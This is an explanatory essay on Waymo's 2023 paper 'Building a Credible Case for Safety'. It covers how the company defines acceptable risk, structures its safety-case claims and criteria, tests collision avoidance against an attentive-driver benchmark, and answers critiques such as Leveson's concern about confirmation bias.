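# Waymo's 2023 Safety-Case Paper, "Building a Credible Case for Safety"

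## What Waymo published and how it defines safety

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* is a paper from the self-driving car company Waymo about how to argue that a driverless taxi service is safe enough for public roads. Waymo began in 2009 as a project inside Google, and by the time of the paper it was carrying passengers in Arizona and California in cars with nobody at the wheel. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. Waymo calls its own system the Waymo Driver. The company released the paper on its website in March 2023 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv that June. Its three primary authors, out of nine, were Francesca Favarò, Laura Fraade-Blanar and Scott Schnelle.

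Waymo was then writing a safety case, and the paper explains the approach behind it without reproducing it. The paper is, in its own words, "a methods paper, not a results paper". According to Waymo's announcement, *A Blueprint for AV Safety*, a safety case explains the system and how the company developed it, sets out the metrics for validating it, and reports how the system actually scored on the validation tests. The paper deals mostly with how to choose and justify methods and metrics. Readers can therefore use it to judge whether Waymo has a sound way of deciding if its cars are safe, assuming Waymo follows it, but not to find out whether the cars are safe.

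Critics of safety cases, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, have warned that companies tend to write them after the fact and fill them with favorable findings. Favarò and colleagues say they published their method first to ease that worry, much as a scientist registers a study plan before collecting data. Publishing the method can only partly ease the worry while the finished case stays private, because outsiders can't check the case against the method.

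### What a safety case is

Favarò and colleagues take their definition of a safety case from UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories produced with the firm Edge Case Research. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by "a body of evidence", that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Because it applies only to a given use and environment, an argument that taxis are safe on dry streets in Phoenix doesn't show that trucks are safe on a snowy highway. UL 4600 sets the minimum topics to cover but lets developers choose how to generate and lay out the argument, and the paper presents Waymo's attempt at this.

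Safety cases are much older than self-driving cars, and disasters did a lot to spread their use. Favaro (2023), in a summary also titled *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, mentions the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, after which investigators had to ask what would adequately demonstrate safety. Britain's Ministry of Defence formalized the idea in its standards, and NASA has its own version, the "risk-informed safety case".

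Waymo's competitor Aurora had made a safety case framework public before Waymo did. Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* (2021) described it as a series of layered claims with evidence for each. Aurora's head of safety, Nat Beuse, thought this more meaningful than counting how often a backup driver takes over or how many millions of miles a company has logged. Axios noted that Waymo based its claim to lead the field on its mileage.

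### Why Waymo wrote one

On October 8, 2020, Waymo opened its driverless rides in Phoenix to the general public. Later that month, in *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020), it announced that it was also publishing the process it had used to judge the cars ready. Webb and Smith's *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) gives a fuller account and sorts the company's methods into three layers. The hardware layer covers the vehicle, its sensors and its computers, and includes backup steering and brakes. The behavioral layer covers how the software drives, which Waymo tests in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. The operations layer includes fleet support and the handling of safety concerns from riders and staff. The Waymo Safety Board, a group of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, oversees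 all three layers and resolves safety issues.

Webb and Smith had reviewed the outside proposals for measuring the safety of automated vehicles and found no widely accepted answer to the question "How safe is safe enough?" and no agreement on any single metric. Waymo therefore relied on its own combination of methods. To approve a launch, its executives examined the output of each method and applied "careful safety and engineering judgment".

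In the 2020 account, Webb and Smith describe many kinds of test and a body that makes decisions, but say little about why passing those particular tests should be enough. Favarò and colleagues treat the 2020 methods as the source of the evidence in the safety case. The case itself has to give reasons to believe that the evidence is good and that there is enough of it. Waymo's later web page, *Our Approach to Safety*, describes the company's safety framework as "pressure-tested by our Safety Case".

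Waymo had a regulatory interest too. In December 2020 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, published *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety*, which requested public comment on how the agency should define and assess the safety of these systems. Waymo responded in April 2021. According to Favarò and colleagues, it proposed phasing in regulation, with each manufacturer certifying its own safety case in the first phase.

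American vehicle law already relies on self-certification. NHTSA explains that the federal government does not approve vehicles before they go on sale, and that manufacturers certify that they meet the applicable standards. The government writes those standards, but it had none for how well an automated system drives. It did not promise any until September 2026, in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Under Waymo's first phase, the manufacturer would therefore presumably write the argument, choose the tests and vouch for the outcome.

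Members of Congress have since proposed a mandatory safety case in the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill introduced that February. The bill would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Michael Brooks, director of the Center for Auto Safety, called the draft language "problematic" at a hearing because it didn't require companies to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported.

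### From risk to "safe"

Waymo defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. The phrase comes from automotive standards, but Favarò and colleagues say it is also a legal requirement for putting vehicles on American roads, since the statutory definition of motor vehicle safety is based on the same idea. To make the phrase something an engineer can test, they compare definitions from three standards: UL 4600; ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics; and ISO 21448, which covers systems that are dangerous even when they work as designed.

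ISO 26262 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so frequent scrapes and very rare deaths can both be serious risks. A risk is unreasonable if it is "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context" according to "valid societal moral concepts". Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have taken measures to reduce it. An acceptance criterion is a stated test, qualitative or quantitative, that the residual risk must pass. A validation target is the value a developer must reach to argue that it has met the criterion.

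Acceptance criteria and validation targets are easy to confuse. As an invented example, suppose a company's acceptance criterion is at most one injury crash per million miles. The company cannot observe its true rate, only count crashes over the miles it drives, so it sets a validation target of three million miles without an injury crash. If the true rate were exactly one per million miles and crashes were independent of one another, the chance of meeting that target would be e⁻³, or about 5 percent. Meeting it would therefore let the company argue, with about 95 percent confidence, that it satisfies the acceptance criterion.

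The same arithmetic shows why a company cannot demonstrate safety through driving alone. American roads have a little more than one death per hundred million miles, so the corresponding target is well above two hundred million miles without a death. Webb and Smith cite a RAND Corporation estimate of hundreds of millions of miles, perhaps billions. Waymo had driven 74,000 miles without a human driver when Webb and Smith wrote, and about a million when Favarò and colleagues did. Waymo therefore relies on simulation and many partial tests, and needs an argument to tie them together.

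Favarò and colleagues start from the observation that no activity is free of risk, so their definition of safety does not require zero risk. A taxi service can meet the definition and still injure people. Neither one crash nor a month without crashes is enough to show whether a safety case of this kind is correct. Whether the service counts as safe depends on where the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk falls.

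The definitions don't specify who decides how much risk is acceptable. ISO 26262 refers to risk "judged" unacceptable according to society's moral concepts, but doesn't specify who judges or how to find out what those concepts are. UL 4600 defines "acceptable" as sufficient to achieve the overall level of risk determined in the safety case, which is the developer's own document. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge a need for public consensus and hope their paper will encourage discussion of it, but they offer no method for reaching one. In practice, Waymo selects the criteria and its executives approve the launch. Some states, including California, issue permits, but the federal regulator acts mainly after launch, through recalls.

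Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who helped write UL 4600, thinks the definition sets too low a bar. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) reads absence of unreasonable risk as "not dangerous enough to be recalled", and asks the audience whether they would choose to eat something poisonous, non-toxic or edible. Koopman (2024) hypothesized that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. A fleet could crash far less often than human drivers and still fail that test repeatedly if any attentive person would have prevented the few crashes it had. Koopman would also define risk by how much a loss matters to stakeholders, and would count losses such as environmental damage and harm to society.

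Waymo's paper partly addresses this objection. Favarò and colleagues report that some of the company's methods consider legal risk and people's subjective sense of risk, as well as injury and property damage. They do not say how much weight the first two carry relative to the others.

### What the argument covers

The safety case covers rider-only operation, meaning service with no human driver in the vehicle. It excludes test drives with a trained specialist on board and Waymo Via, the company's goods-delivery program, although Via used the same Waymo Driver. It assesses the whole Waymo One ride service, including dispatching, rider support, roadside assistance and remote assistance as well as the driving software. Remote assistance staff can give a car information and direction, but they do not drive it.

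Favarò and colleagues justify the choice by noting that Waymo operates an entire fleet, so a thorough assessment is possible only at the level of the service. A later incident supports their reasoning. Smart Cities Dive reports that some Waymo vehicles stopped and blocked traffic when a blackout in San Francisco darkened the traffic signals. Waiting at a dead signal is a nuisance when one car does it, and an assessment of that car's driving might even credit its caution, but several cars waiting at once can obstruct the street and delay ambulances.

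*Building a Credible Case for Safety* is organized around three perspectives: layered, dynamic and credible. The layered approach breaks risk down by its source and, for the car's driving behavior, maps acceptance criteria along five dimensions. The dynamic approach follows the safety judgment from development to release and then on the road. The credible approach centers on the Case Credibility Assessment, Waymo's method for judging whether its argument and evidence should be believed. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a 2025 follow-up by Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, adds twelve criteria for approving a deployment.

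The layered approach begins with hazards, or potential sources of harm, in three categories:

- Architectural hazards are built into the vehicle platform by design choices. The paper's example is a blind spot that results from the type and placement of the sensors.
- Behavioral hazards arise from the way the car drives, whether its designers intended that behavior or not. The example is getting too close to other road users.
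- In-service operational hazards arise because the car works within a complicated ecosystem, and they belong to neither of the other categories. The examples are badly secured cargo (an odd choice for a paper that has just set the delivery business aside) and a malicious person gaining access to the vehicle.

These are the three layers from 2020, with two renamed. "Hardware" became "architectural" because the category may include software architecture. "Operations" became "in-service operational", partly to exclude hazards that belong to testing.

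Favarò and colleagues admit in a footnote that the categories overlap, and say they keep them because they help divide the work among Waymo's teams. For example, a blind spot is an architectural hazard, but driving more slowly, one remedy for a blocked view, is behavioral. An electronic fault can also show up as bad driving. Covering a hazard twice takes some extra effort but does no other harm. It is worse if each team assumes that a problem on the boundary belongs to another team. Favarò and colleagues respond that several of Waymo's methods cover all three layers and can catch problems where the layers meet.

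"Building a Credible Case for Safety" explicitly assumes that Waymo can identify a sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards and that the three categories will cover it. The categories cover the list almost by construction, since the third includes whatever the other two leave out. Identifying the hazards is harder because it depends on what Waymo's engineers discover about open traffic, and a hazard that nobody has identified has no acceptance criterion of its own.

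## From hazards to acceptance criteria

Once Waymo's engineers have identified a hazard, they trace how it could end in harm. Favarò and colleagues adapt this causal chain from several automotive standards, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It begins with a triggering condition, such as an electronic fault, a scene the software handles poorly, or a cyberattack. The condition produces a hazardous behavior, which causes harm only if someone is exposed to the hazard and nobody brings the situation under control in time.

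Suppose low sun washes out a camera image and a car fails to slow for a crosswalk. The glare is the triggering condition and the failure to slow is the hazardous behavior. If the crosswalk is empty, nothing happens. If a woman is crossing, she may jump back, or the car may detect her late and brake hard. ISO 26262 defines control by the reactions of the people involved, which includes her jump but not the car's braking. Favarò and colleagues would count the braking too, though they note that the industry is still debating this. With nobody at the wheel, an analysis would seem incomplete without it.

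Waymo can place an indicator, or measurement, at any point on the chain. Leading indicators, such as how often cars approach crosswalks too fast, are near the start, and lagging indicators, such as the number of pedestrians struck, are at the end. Lagging indicators measure the harm itself, but the data take years to accumulate. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes, over more than 220 million miles through March 2026. For the first million of those miles, *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) counts 20 contacts with other vehicles or objects and no reported injuries, far too little data to estimate a rate of serious injury.

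A new software release has no driverless crash record, so Waymo has to predict one. Leading indicators are available before launch, but improving them makes people safer only if they are actually linked to harm.

### The five dimensions

Each acceptance criterion uses one or more indicators. Favarò and colleagues place the criteria for behavioral hazards in a five-dimensional space to see whether they leave gaps.

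Severity potential is how bad the consequences could be. It is low for a bumper scrape in a parking lot and high for hitting a cyclist at speed. Waymo estimates injuries with the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal), and with statistical models that relate features of a crash, such as the change in velocity, to the chance of injury. Because a harmless contact can be a warning, Waymo's analysts look for minor events that could have been serious in slightly different circumstances.

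Conflict role is the part the Waymo car plays in a dangerous encounter. The initiator is the road user who first does something surprising, and the responder is the one who reacts. A Waymo car is the initiator if it changes lanes into a cyclist's path, and the responder if another driver runs a red light in front of it. The roles don't determine legal fault. Favarò and colleagues separate them partly because an automated car may surprise people in ways that human drivers don't, and tests based on human crashes could miss those surprises.

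Behavioral capability has three classes. Regulatory compliance means following traffic law, for example by stopping at a stop sign. Conflict avoidance means preventing a conflict from starting. Waymo (2022) gives the example of slowing early to let a vehicle ahead make an unprotected left turn. Collision avoidance means braking or swerving once a conflict has begun.

Functional status separates nominal operation, in which everything works, from degraded operation, such as driving on after a sensor fails. "Nominal" describes the condition of the car, so an emergency swerve is still nominal if the car has no faults. Criteria for degraded operation are harder to set because human driving offers few comparisons. Human drivers also have tire blowouts, but data on them are scarce, and a failure of the driving computer may have no human equivalent.

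Level of aggregation describes the criterion, while the other four dimensions describe the driving. An event-level criterion applies to what the car did in one situation, such as a near miss with a child, and an aggregate criterion applies to a rate, such as crashes per million miles.

Leaving severity aside, two roles, three capabilities, two states of function and two levels of aggregation give 24 combinations. Waymo aims to cover them with several overlapping methods because it thinks no single method can cover them all.

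### Why one level is not enough

A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still consistently behave badly in rare situations. For example, a fleet might have two crashes per million miles, compared with four for human drivers, but not yield to people in wheelchairs. If such encounters are rare, they might raise the fleet's rate only from 2.00 to 2.01. The fleet would easily pass the aggregate criterion, but anyone who watched one of the encounters would say it fails.

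Crashes can also seem acceptable one by one but happen too often overall. If in every crash another driver ran into the back of a Waymo car that had braked abruptly but lawfully, a reviewer might excuse each one. Yet if these crashes happened at twice the human rate, something would be wrong with how the cars brake. Favarò and colleagues therefore want both event-level and aggregate criteria. They add that aggregate figures may involve extrapolation, so reviewers can't always trace a rate back to particular events. Waymo would also have to use event-level criteria to address Philip Koopman's concern about crashes that any attentive person would have avoided.

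### Collision avoidance testing

Favarò and colleagues illustrate the framework with Waymo's collision avoidance testing, which Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. The program tests how the Waymo Driver responds when another road user does something unexpected and only an urgent maneuver will help.

Engineers collect scenarios from human crash and near-crash records, Waymo's own driving data and analysis of the places where the cars will operate. Staff act out safe versions of many of these scenarios on a closed track while a car records them with its sensors. The engineers then alter the positions or speeds in simulation until a collision becomes likely. They build a scenario entirely in software if it is too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as one at high speed. Waymo tests the candidate release on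 every scenario in simulation. To check the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 of the scenarios on a track with soft mannequins, and requires the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as occur on the track.

The benchmark is the NIEON model, a simulated driver who is never impaired and always has eyes on the conflict. Its response time comes from data on human drivers who were looking at the road, and has the form

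response time = a + b × ramp-up time,

where the ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. A car that lurches out of a driveway has a short ramp-up and gets a fast response. Lowering *a* makes the model quicker, which is roughly like choosing a better driver from the human population. Waymo uses a lower *a*, and so a stricter benchmark, for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

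Waymo then runs the model with braking alone, braking while steering left, and braking while steering right, and keeps the best result. A human driver has to pick one of these, and nobody drives with the model's unbroken attention, so in these respects the benchmark sets a higher standard than an ordinary driver meets.

To pass, the Waymo Driver must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON. A collision between vehicles is a serious injury event if the estimated chance of a serious injury is at least 5 percent. The threshold is 1.5 percent for child pedestrians and 10 percent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The comparison applies separately to each group of similar scenarios, so that good performance against red-light runners can't make up for poor performance around pedestrians.

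For the launch in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 such groups, plus two broad groups for vehicles and for vulnerable road users. About 48 percent of the scenarios involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the criterion on both counts, but they give no scores for the groups, so a reader can't tell by how much it passed.

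*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study that Waymo first released in 2022, gives more detailed figures. It simulated 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The Waymo Driver prevented 12 of the collisions and removed 93 percent of the serious injury risk, while NIEON prevented 10 and removed 84 percent. A difference of two crashes is weak evidence that one is better than the other. The study is stronger evidence that NIEON is a demanding benchmark, since an attentive driver of this kind would have prevented most of these fatal crashes.

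One result from the San Francisco and Phoenix tests shows that the scores can be hard to interpret. In one group of scenarios with crossing pedestrians, the new release had more simulated collisions than the old one. The old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder. Waymo's reviewers considered the new behavior more cautious. The group still met the criterion, partly because the change also affected when NIEON began its own maneuvers, and the reviewers left the software unchanged. That decision may well have been right, but it relied on their judgment of individual events to discount the higher number of collisions.

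Collision avoidance testing covers one of the 24 combinations, in which the Waymo car is the responder, it tries to avoid a collision, all its systems work, and the results are judged in aggregate. The testing provides weaker evidence at the high end of the severity scale. It doesn't cover sensor failures, compliance with traffic law, conflicts that the Waymo car starts, or the early slowing that prevents a conflict. It also leaves out some consequences of the avoidance maneuver, such as a third car hitting the Waymo car after it swerves into the next lane. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur in traffic, so nobody can turn the results into a crash rate.

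Waymo staff have differed on whether the NIEON comparison is an aggregate or an event-level test. Favarò and colleagues call it aggregate, while Victor, in *Carefully managing risk as we scale*, presents it as event-level. Kusano and colleagues describe a mixture, in which the reference driver allows comparison of single scenarios but the pass mark applies to groups of them.

Two gaps within the test's scope are more worrying. First, the test can miss software failures in situations a person would handle easily, because Waymo concentrates on scenarios that NIEON sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Waymo's reasoning is that very easy scenarios wouldn't separate the two drivers. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave such failures to other methods, including hazard analysis and large-scale simulation of ordinary driving. Second, the scenario library was incomplete. When Waymo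 reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road testing in which its car was the responder, 106 of them, about a quarter, had no match in the library, which is a lot to miss after a decade of such testing. Kusano and colleagues emphasize that most did have a match, and they added scenarios to cover the rest.

Waymo has since developed a successor to NIEON called ReD, for "Reference Driver", which it uses to assess how well the Waymo Driver avoids crashes (Waymo, 2026). NIEON mainly models when a person would react. ReD also models how the driver's beliefs change and which maneuver the driver chooses, so it doesn't need three attempts. It can also represent a driver who anticipates trouble, which could extend the benchmark to conflict avoidance. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) fitted the underlying model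 by hand to human behavior in two situations, a braking lead car and an oncoming car that crosses the center line. They then tested it with the same settings on a third, a car that fails to yield at an intersection. They report that the model closely reproduced human response times and choices of maneuver. Three situations are a small sample of city traffic, but Waymo has released the research code for noncommercial use, so outsiders can test others.

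### The twelve criteria

As of 2023, Waymo had published one worked example but no full list of criteria. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro et al., May 2025) gives the full list of twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it approves a release, and indicates which of the three hazard layers each one addresses.

| Criterion | What Waymo checks | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Whether engineers have completed the hazard analyses and acted on them | All three |
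| 2. Cybersecurity | How feasible and how damaging an attack would be | Architectural |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its tests | All three |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Emergency responses, against a reference driver | Behavioral |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Expected crash rates, against human drivers | Behavioral |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving | Behavioral |
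| 7. Rules of the road compliance | Performance on traffic law | Behavioral |
| 8. Vulnerable road user interactions | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Behavioral |
| 9. High severity assessment | Performance where serious injury is likely, and how often new scenarios of this kind turn up | Behavioral |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, by their worst plausible outcome | Architectural, behavioral |
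| 11. Risk management | Known risks that remain above "very low" | All three |
| 12. Field safety | New sources of harm in the operating fleet | All three |

Predicted collision risk is the criterion closest to what most people mean by safety. Waymo estimates how many crashes per million miles the new release will have at each level of severity, and compares the estimate with an adjusted human benchmark. The estimate combines real collisions with simulated ones. For instance, if a test driver took over to prevent a crash, Waymo simulates what would have happened without the takeover. Reviewers then consider how confident they are in the difference from human drivers, whether the release improves on earlier ones, and how it behaves in particular kinds of encounter.

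That comparison has a problem that Favaro and colleagues, in the 2023 paper on safety outcomes, call a "credibility paradox". Waymo's cars detect even trivial contacts, so its data are best for minor crashes. Human data are worst for those crashes, because an estimated 60 percent of crashes with only property damage, and 24 percent of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. For severe crashes the human records are good, but Waymo has few cases. Waymo's remedies include supplementing police records with dashcam footage and studies of everyday driving.

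The impeded progress criterion covers cars that stop where they shouldn't. Waymo compares predicted rates of improper stops, strandings and slow driving with target rates, and pays attention to stops near high-speed routes and to delays for other vehicles. It also estimates how much these events add to the collision rate. Waymo cars failed in this way during the San Francisco blackout, when they blocked traffic at dark signals. Waymo maps the criterion only to the behavioral layer, although clearing a stranded car also takes remote staff and roadside crews.

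Risk management is a process-based criterion, so Waymo judges whether people have carried out a procedure properly. Engineers look for gaps between how the car should behave and how they expect it to behave, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity. Any risk still above "very low" after mitigation becomes an "Escalated Issue". Waymo meets the criterion when the right people have reviewed and approved each issue and the team is meeting its deadlines. As worded, the criterion allows a release with a known risk above "very low" if the right people have approved it.

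Favaro and colleagues give four examples of process-based criteria: system safety, verification and validation, risk management, and field safety. Of the twelve acceptance criteria, only these four map to the in-service operational layer. The criteria for dispatching, remote assistance and maintenance are therefore largely about how thoroughly the work is done. Waymo also reviews operational readiness, but separately from the twelve criteria.

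### Objections to the framework

The most obvious omission is the numerical targets a release must meet, which neither the 2023 paper nor the 2025 paper gives. The 2025 description of the high severity assessment has "X%" in place of a figure. Favaro and colleagues reply that industry and regulators will have to agree first on which metrics to use and then on minimum benchmarks. *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo's summary of the paper, also cites the lack of consensus on how to determine readiness.

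That is a good reason not to propose a number for the whole industry, but it doesn't explain why Waymo withholds its own, which it sets before each review. Developers don't need an industry agreement to derive a target. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the procedure under ISO 21448: choose a benchmark such as the human crash rate, derive an acceptance criterion from it, and translate that into validation targets with clear pass and fail conditions. Favaro and colleagues refer readers to other Waymo papers that explain how it sets some of its targets. Waymo has published the most about its collision avoidance testing, but not the value of *a* that sets how quickly its benchmark, NIEON, responds. The 2022 rule required performance "as good or better" than NIEON in every group. The 2025 version has "minimum passing scores" that vary between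 groups, but doesn't give their values.

A second objection is that the 2023 paper works out the dimensions only for the behavioral layer. Favarò and colleagues explain that automated driving poses unique problems and has less mature guidance, while the other layers can borrow from similar applications. This is convincing for brakes and wiring, but less so for remote assistance to a large driverless fleet, which has little history to borrow from. The 2025 paper adds only a footnote stating that the other two layers keep severity, functional status and level of aggregation, and add their own subjects, such as sensors and computing for the architectural layer, or rider interaction and depot management for the operational layer.

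Favarò and colleagues also do not derive the five dimensions. They say that Waymo's experience led to them, and they cite standards and regulatory work that draw similar distinctions. Yet the case for complete coverage depends on having the right dimensions, because coverage could look complete even if a dimension were missing. The type of road user is a plausible missing dimension. Waymo sets a stricter benchmark for pedestrians and cyclists and later gave vulnerable road users a criterion of their own, but the framework has no dimension for who is at risk. Favarò and colleagues call the five a "baseline" and expect the framework to evolve, so they could add one.

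Waymo doesn't add the risks up. Favaro and colleagues say a fully quantitative total across such different sources of harm "is not currently achievable". Other researchers are more optimistic, at least about crashes. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes multiplying each scenario's frequency by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then summing the products over all scenarios in the operational design domain. This gives one risk estimate with a confidence interval.

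Waymo's predicted collision rates already provide part of a total for risk. Including everything else would be much harder, since it would require a probability that someone hacks the fleet and a common unit for a blocked ambulance and a broken leg. Waymo's caution about calculating a total is reasonable, but without one, nothing in the published method determines how much a strong result on one criterion can offset a weak result on another. Favaro and colleagues say that no criterion dominates the rest and that a single failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable. The final step is a "qualitative aggregation" by Waymo's reviewers, much like the "necessary judgment" that *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* described in 2020.

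## How the claims are written, checked and used to approve a release

Waymo's reviewers judge each release by weighing the results of many methods, and Waymo's safety case sets out the reasons to trust those methods. Waymo approves releases under its safety framework, which consists of its principles, test methods and governance. According to the 2025 paper by Favaro and colleagues, Waymo uses the safety case to document and explain the framework, then to test whether it is valid and whether staff follow it. For example, the framework requires engineers to compare the car with a simulated attentive driver, so Waymo has to argue in the safety case that this comparison is sensible.

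Waymo's public safety page is less consistent about the difference between the framework and the safety case. In one place, Waymo describes its readiness methods as "defined in our Safety Case". In another, it says it uses the framework to determine readiness and the safety case to analyze whether that process is appropriate. The second description matches the 2025 paper.

### The claim template and the argument table

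The twelve acceptance criteria form the branches of the safety case, and each branch starts from the same template. In the 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues give it one claim and two subclaims:

- Claim: the acceptance criterion is an explicit test of predicted rider-only performance, mapped to the appropriate dimensions for the given context.
- Subclaim 1: the criterion is reasonable.
- Subclaim 2: the method provides credible evidence that the system meets the criterion.

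In collision avoidance testing, the Waymo Driver must do at least as well as the NIEON model of an attentive human driver in each group of scenarios. The first subclaim requires Waymo to explain why an attentive human is the right standard, and the second requires it to show that its scenarios and simulator can be trusted. Both are needed because the Waymo Driver could pass without avoiding collisions well enough if the standard were too low or the simulator missed collisions.

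Waymo breaks the subclaims into smaller arguments and enters them in a table. The right-hand column below is an invented example.

| Column | What the authors enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The use the argument applies to, including the planned scale | Rider-only taxis in one city |
| Argument | A numbered statement supporting the claim | The simulator predicts collisions reliably |
| Evidence | A link to internal evidence | A report comparing simulated and track tests |
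| Limitations/Scope | Known weaknesses, and anything left out | No track tests in heavy rain |
| Counter Argument | Alternatives, and why Waymo rejected them | Track tests alone, rejected because staff can't safely stage high-speed conflicts |

The entries are written in ordinary language. Many safety cases instead use diagrams, often in Goal Structuring Notation, which lays out claims as a tree. Favarò and colleagues say they chose prose so that the documents would be easier for staff to use and more likely to last at the company.

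### The Case Credibility Assessment

A completed table can still contain a bad argument, so Waymo devised the Case Credibility Assessment before it wrote the formal safety case. Favarò and colleagues use "credibility" to cover the qualities that UL 4600 requires of a safety case. They assess the credibility of the argument, the evidence and the implementation.

The argument's credibility depends on the reasonableness of each criterion and the suitability of the whole set. Reasonableness covers the choice of indicator and its target. Suitability covers whether the logic is free of fallacies and whether the criteria together support the conclusion that risk is not unreasonable. Twelve reasonable criteria could still be unsuitable as a set if none of them covered a particular hazard.

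Credibility of the evidence also has two parts. The confidence assessment concerns how rigorous the engineering was and how consistently staff carried out the process. The coverage assessment concerns whether the analysis was broad and representative enough. For example, Waymo found that about a quarter of its simulated road-test collisions had no match in its scenario library. This was a coverage problem even if the engineers had run every existing scenario flawlessly.

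The credibility of the implementation depends on whether the company does what its documents describe and keeps those documents up to date. For this, Waymo relies on internal audits, self-assessments and lessons from its operating fleet.

The 2023 paper gives no scale for scoring any of this. *Assessing a Safety Case*, by Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, provides one for the lower part of the structure, working up from individual claims and pieces of evidence. They score each claim for procedural support (whether the company has specified a process) and implementation support (whether it can show that people follow the process). They score the status of each piece of evidence separately.

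Suppose a claim states that engineers investigate every serious simulated collision. A written procedure would give it procedural support, and records of completed investigations would give it implementation support. If the procedure existed but half the investigations were missing, the two scores would differ, and Waymo would know to fix the practice rather than the procedure.

A claim could do well on both scores even if the process were a poor way to find dangerous behavior. The top-down half of the assessment covers whether the process is a good way to find it. Schnelle and colleagues accept that their method is not conclusive on its own, and they intend the results mainly for internal decisions about what to improve.

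### Leveson's objection and Waymo's reply

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. Nancy Leveson considers this confirmation bias a basic weakness of safety cases. Favarò and colleagues report that, according to her 2020 white paper, Goal Structuring Notation can encourage the bias through its tree shape and sharp separation of claims. They concede that the same criticism may apply to Waymo's tables.

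"Building a Credible Case for Safety" responds mainly with the last two columns, which cover limitations and counter-arguments. The limitations column is meant to prevent a tidy, formal argument from making the car seem to perform better than it does. In the counter-argument column, adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, the people writing the claims must name alternatives and explain why they rejected them.

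The limitations column seems more useful against confirmation bias than the counter-argument column. In the template, the counter-argument column holds "notes of the rejection of alternatives", so it lists only alternatives that have already been rejected. Rejecting another way of testing the car is also different from looking for evidence that the car is dangerous. Favarò and colleagues intend the column to include "epistemic defeaters", or reasons to doubt an argument, but without a completed table nobody outside Waymo can tell how serious those doubts are.

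A team led by certified safety experts writes the safety case, independently of the people who developed or run the test methods. Internal specialists, including the owners of the methods, then check that it describes the methods correctly. Another internal reviewer, independent of both groups, looks for bias. The 2025 paper by Favaro and colleagues describes the same arrangement.

This separation should help, because an author who didn't build the simulator has less reason to defend it. But everyone involved works for Waymo, which wants to launch the cars. Waymo calls the safety case, which it has not published, an "independent analysis" of its process. Going by the published description, that means independent of the method owners, not of Waymo.

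Waymo says an independent third-party audit showed that its remote assistance program conforms to industry best practices. The audit's stated scope covers only that program, not the driving software, the twelve criteria or the safety case.

Part of Leveson's objection is about timing, and Waymo's position on this is mixed. Favarò and colleagues say their case includes safety work from the start of development, so it isn't simply an after-the-fact defense. They also describe its arguments as a "translation of existing processes". Starting from existing practice keeps the case close to what employees really do, whereas a company that starts from an ideal argument may have to force its practices to fit. But it also means the authors have to justify methods Waymo already uses, which makes confirmation bias likely.

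Favarò and colleagues note that the quality of a written argument doesn't prove whether the car is good or bad. They are more worried by arguments that lack support or no longer match the service.

### From development to release

Waymo divides its safety work into three stages, together called the safety determination lifecycle. In the first, safety is an "emergent development property" that engineers build in through design, analysis and testing. They do this for a specified vehicle, operation, operational design domain and scale of deployment.

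In the second stage, safety is an "acceptable prediction and/or observation". Waymo has to decide on a particular date whether one configuration is ready for one deployment. Its reviewers combine test results for the new release with road data from earlier releases that still behave enough like it to be relevant.

The third stage, "continuous confidence growth", matters because the approval relies on predictions from the second stage. After launch, staff compare those predictions with the fleet's actual performance and watch for new hazards. They use what they learn in the next development cycle.

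In the second stage, according to Favaro and colleagues, each method has an owner who runs it, proposes targets, and writes and presents a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision and is accountable for it.

The same three levels set the targets before each evaluation cycle, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result. This protection is useful, but outsiders have to take it on trust because Waymo doesn't publish most of the targets.

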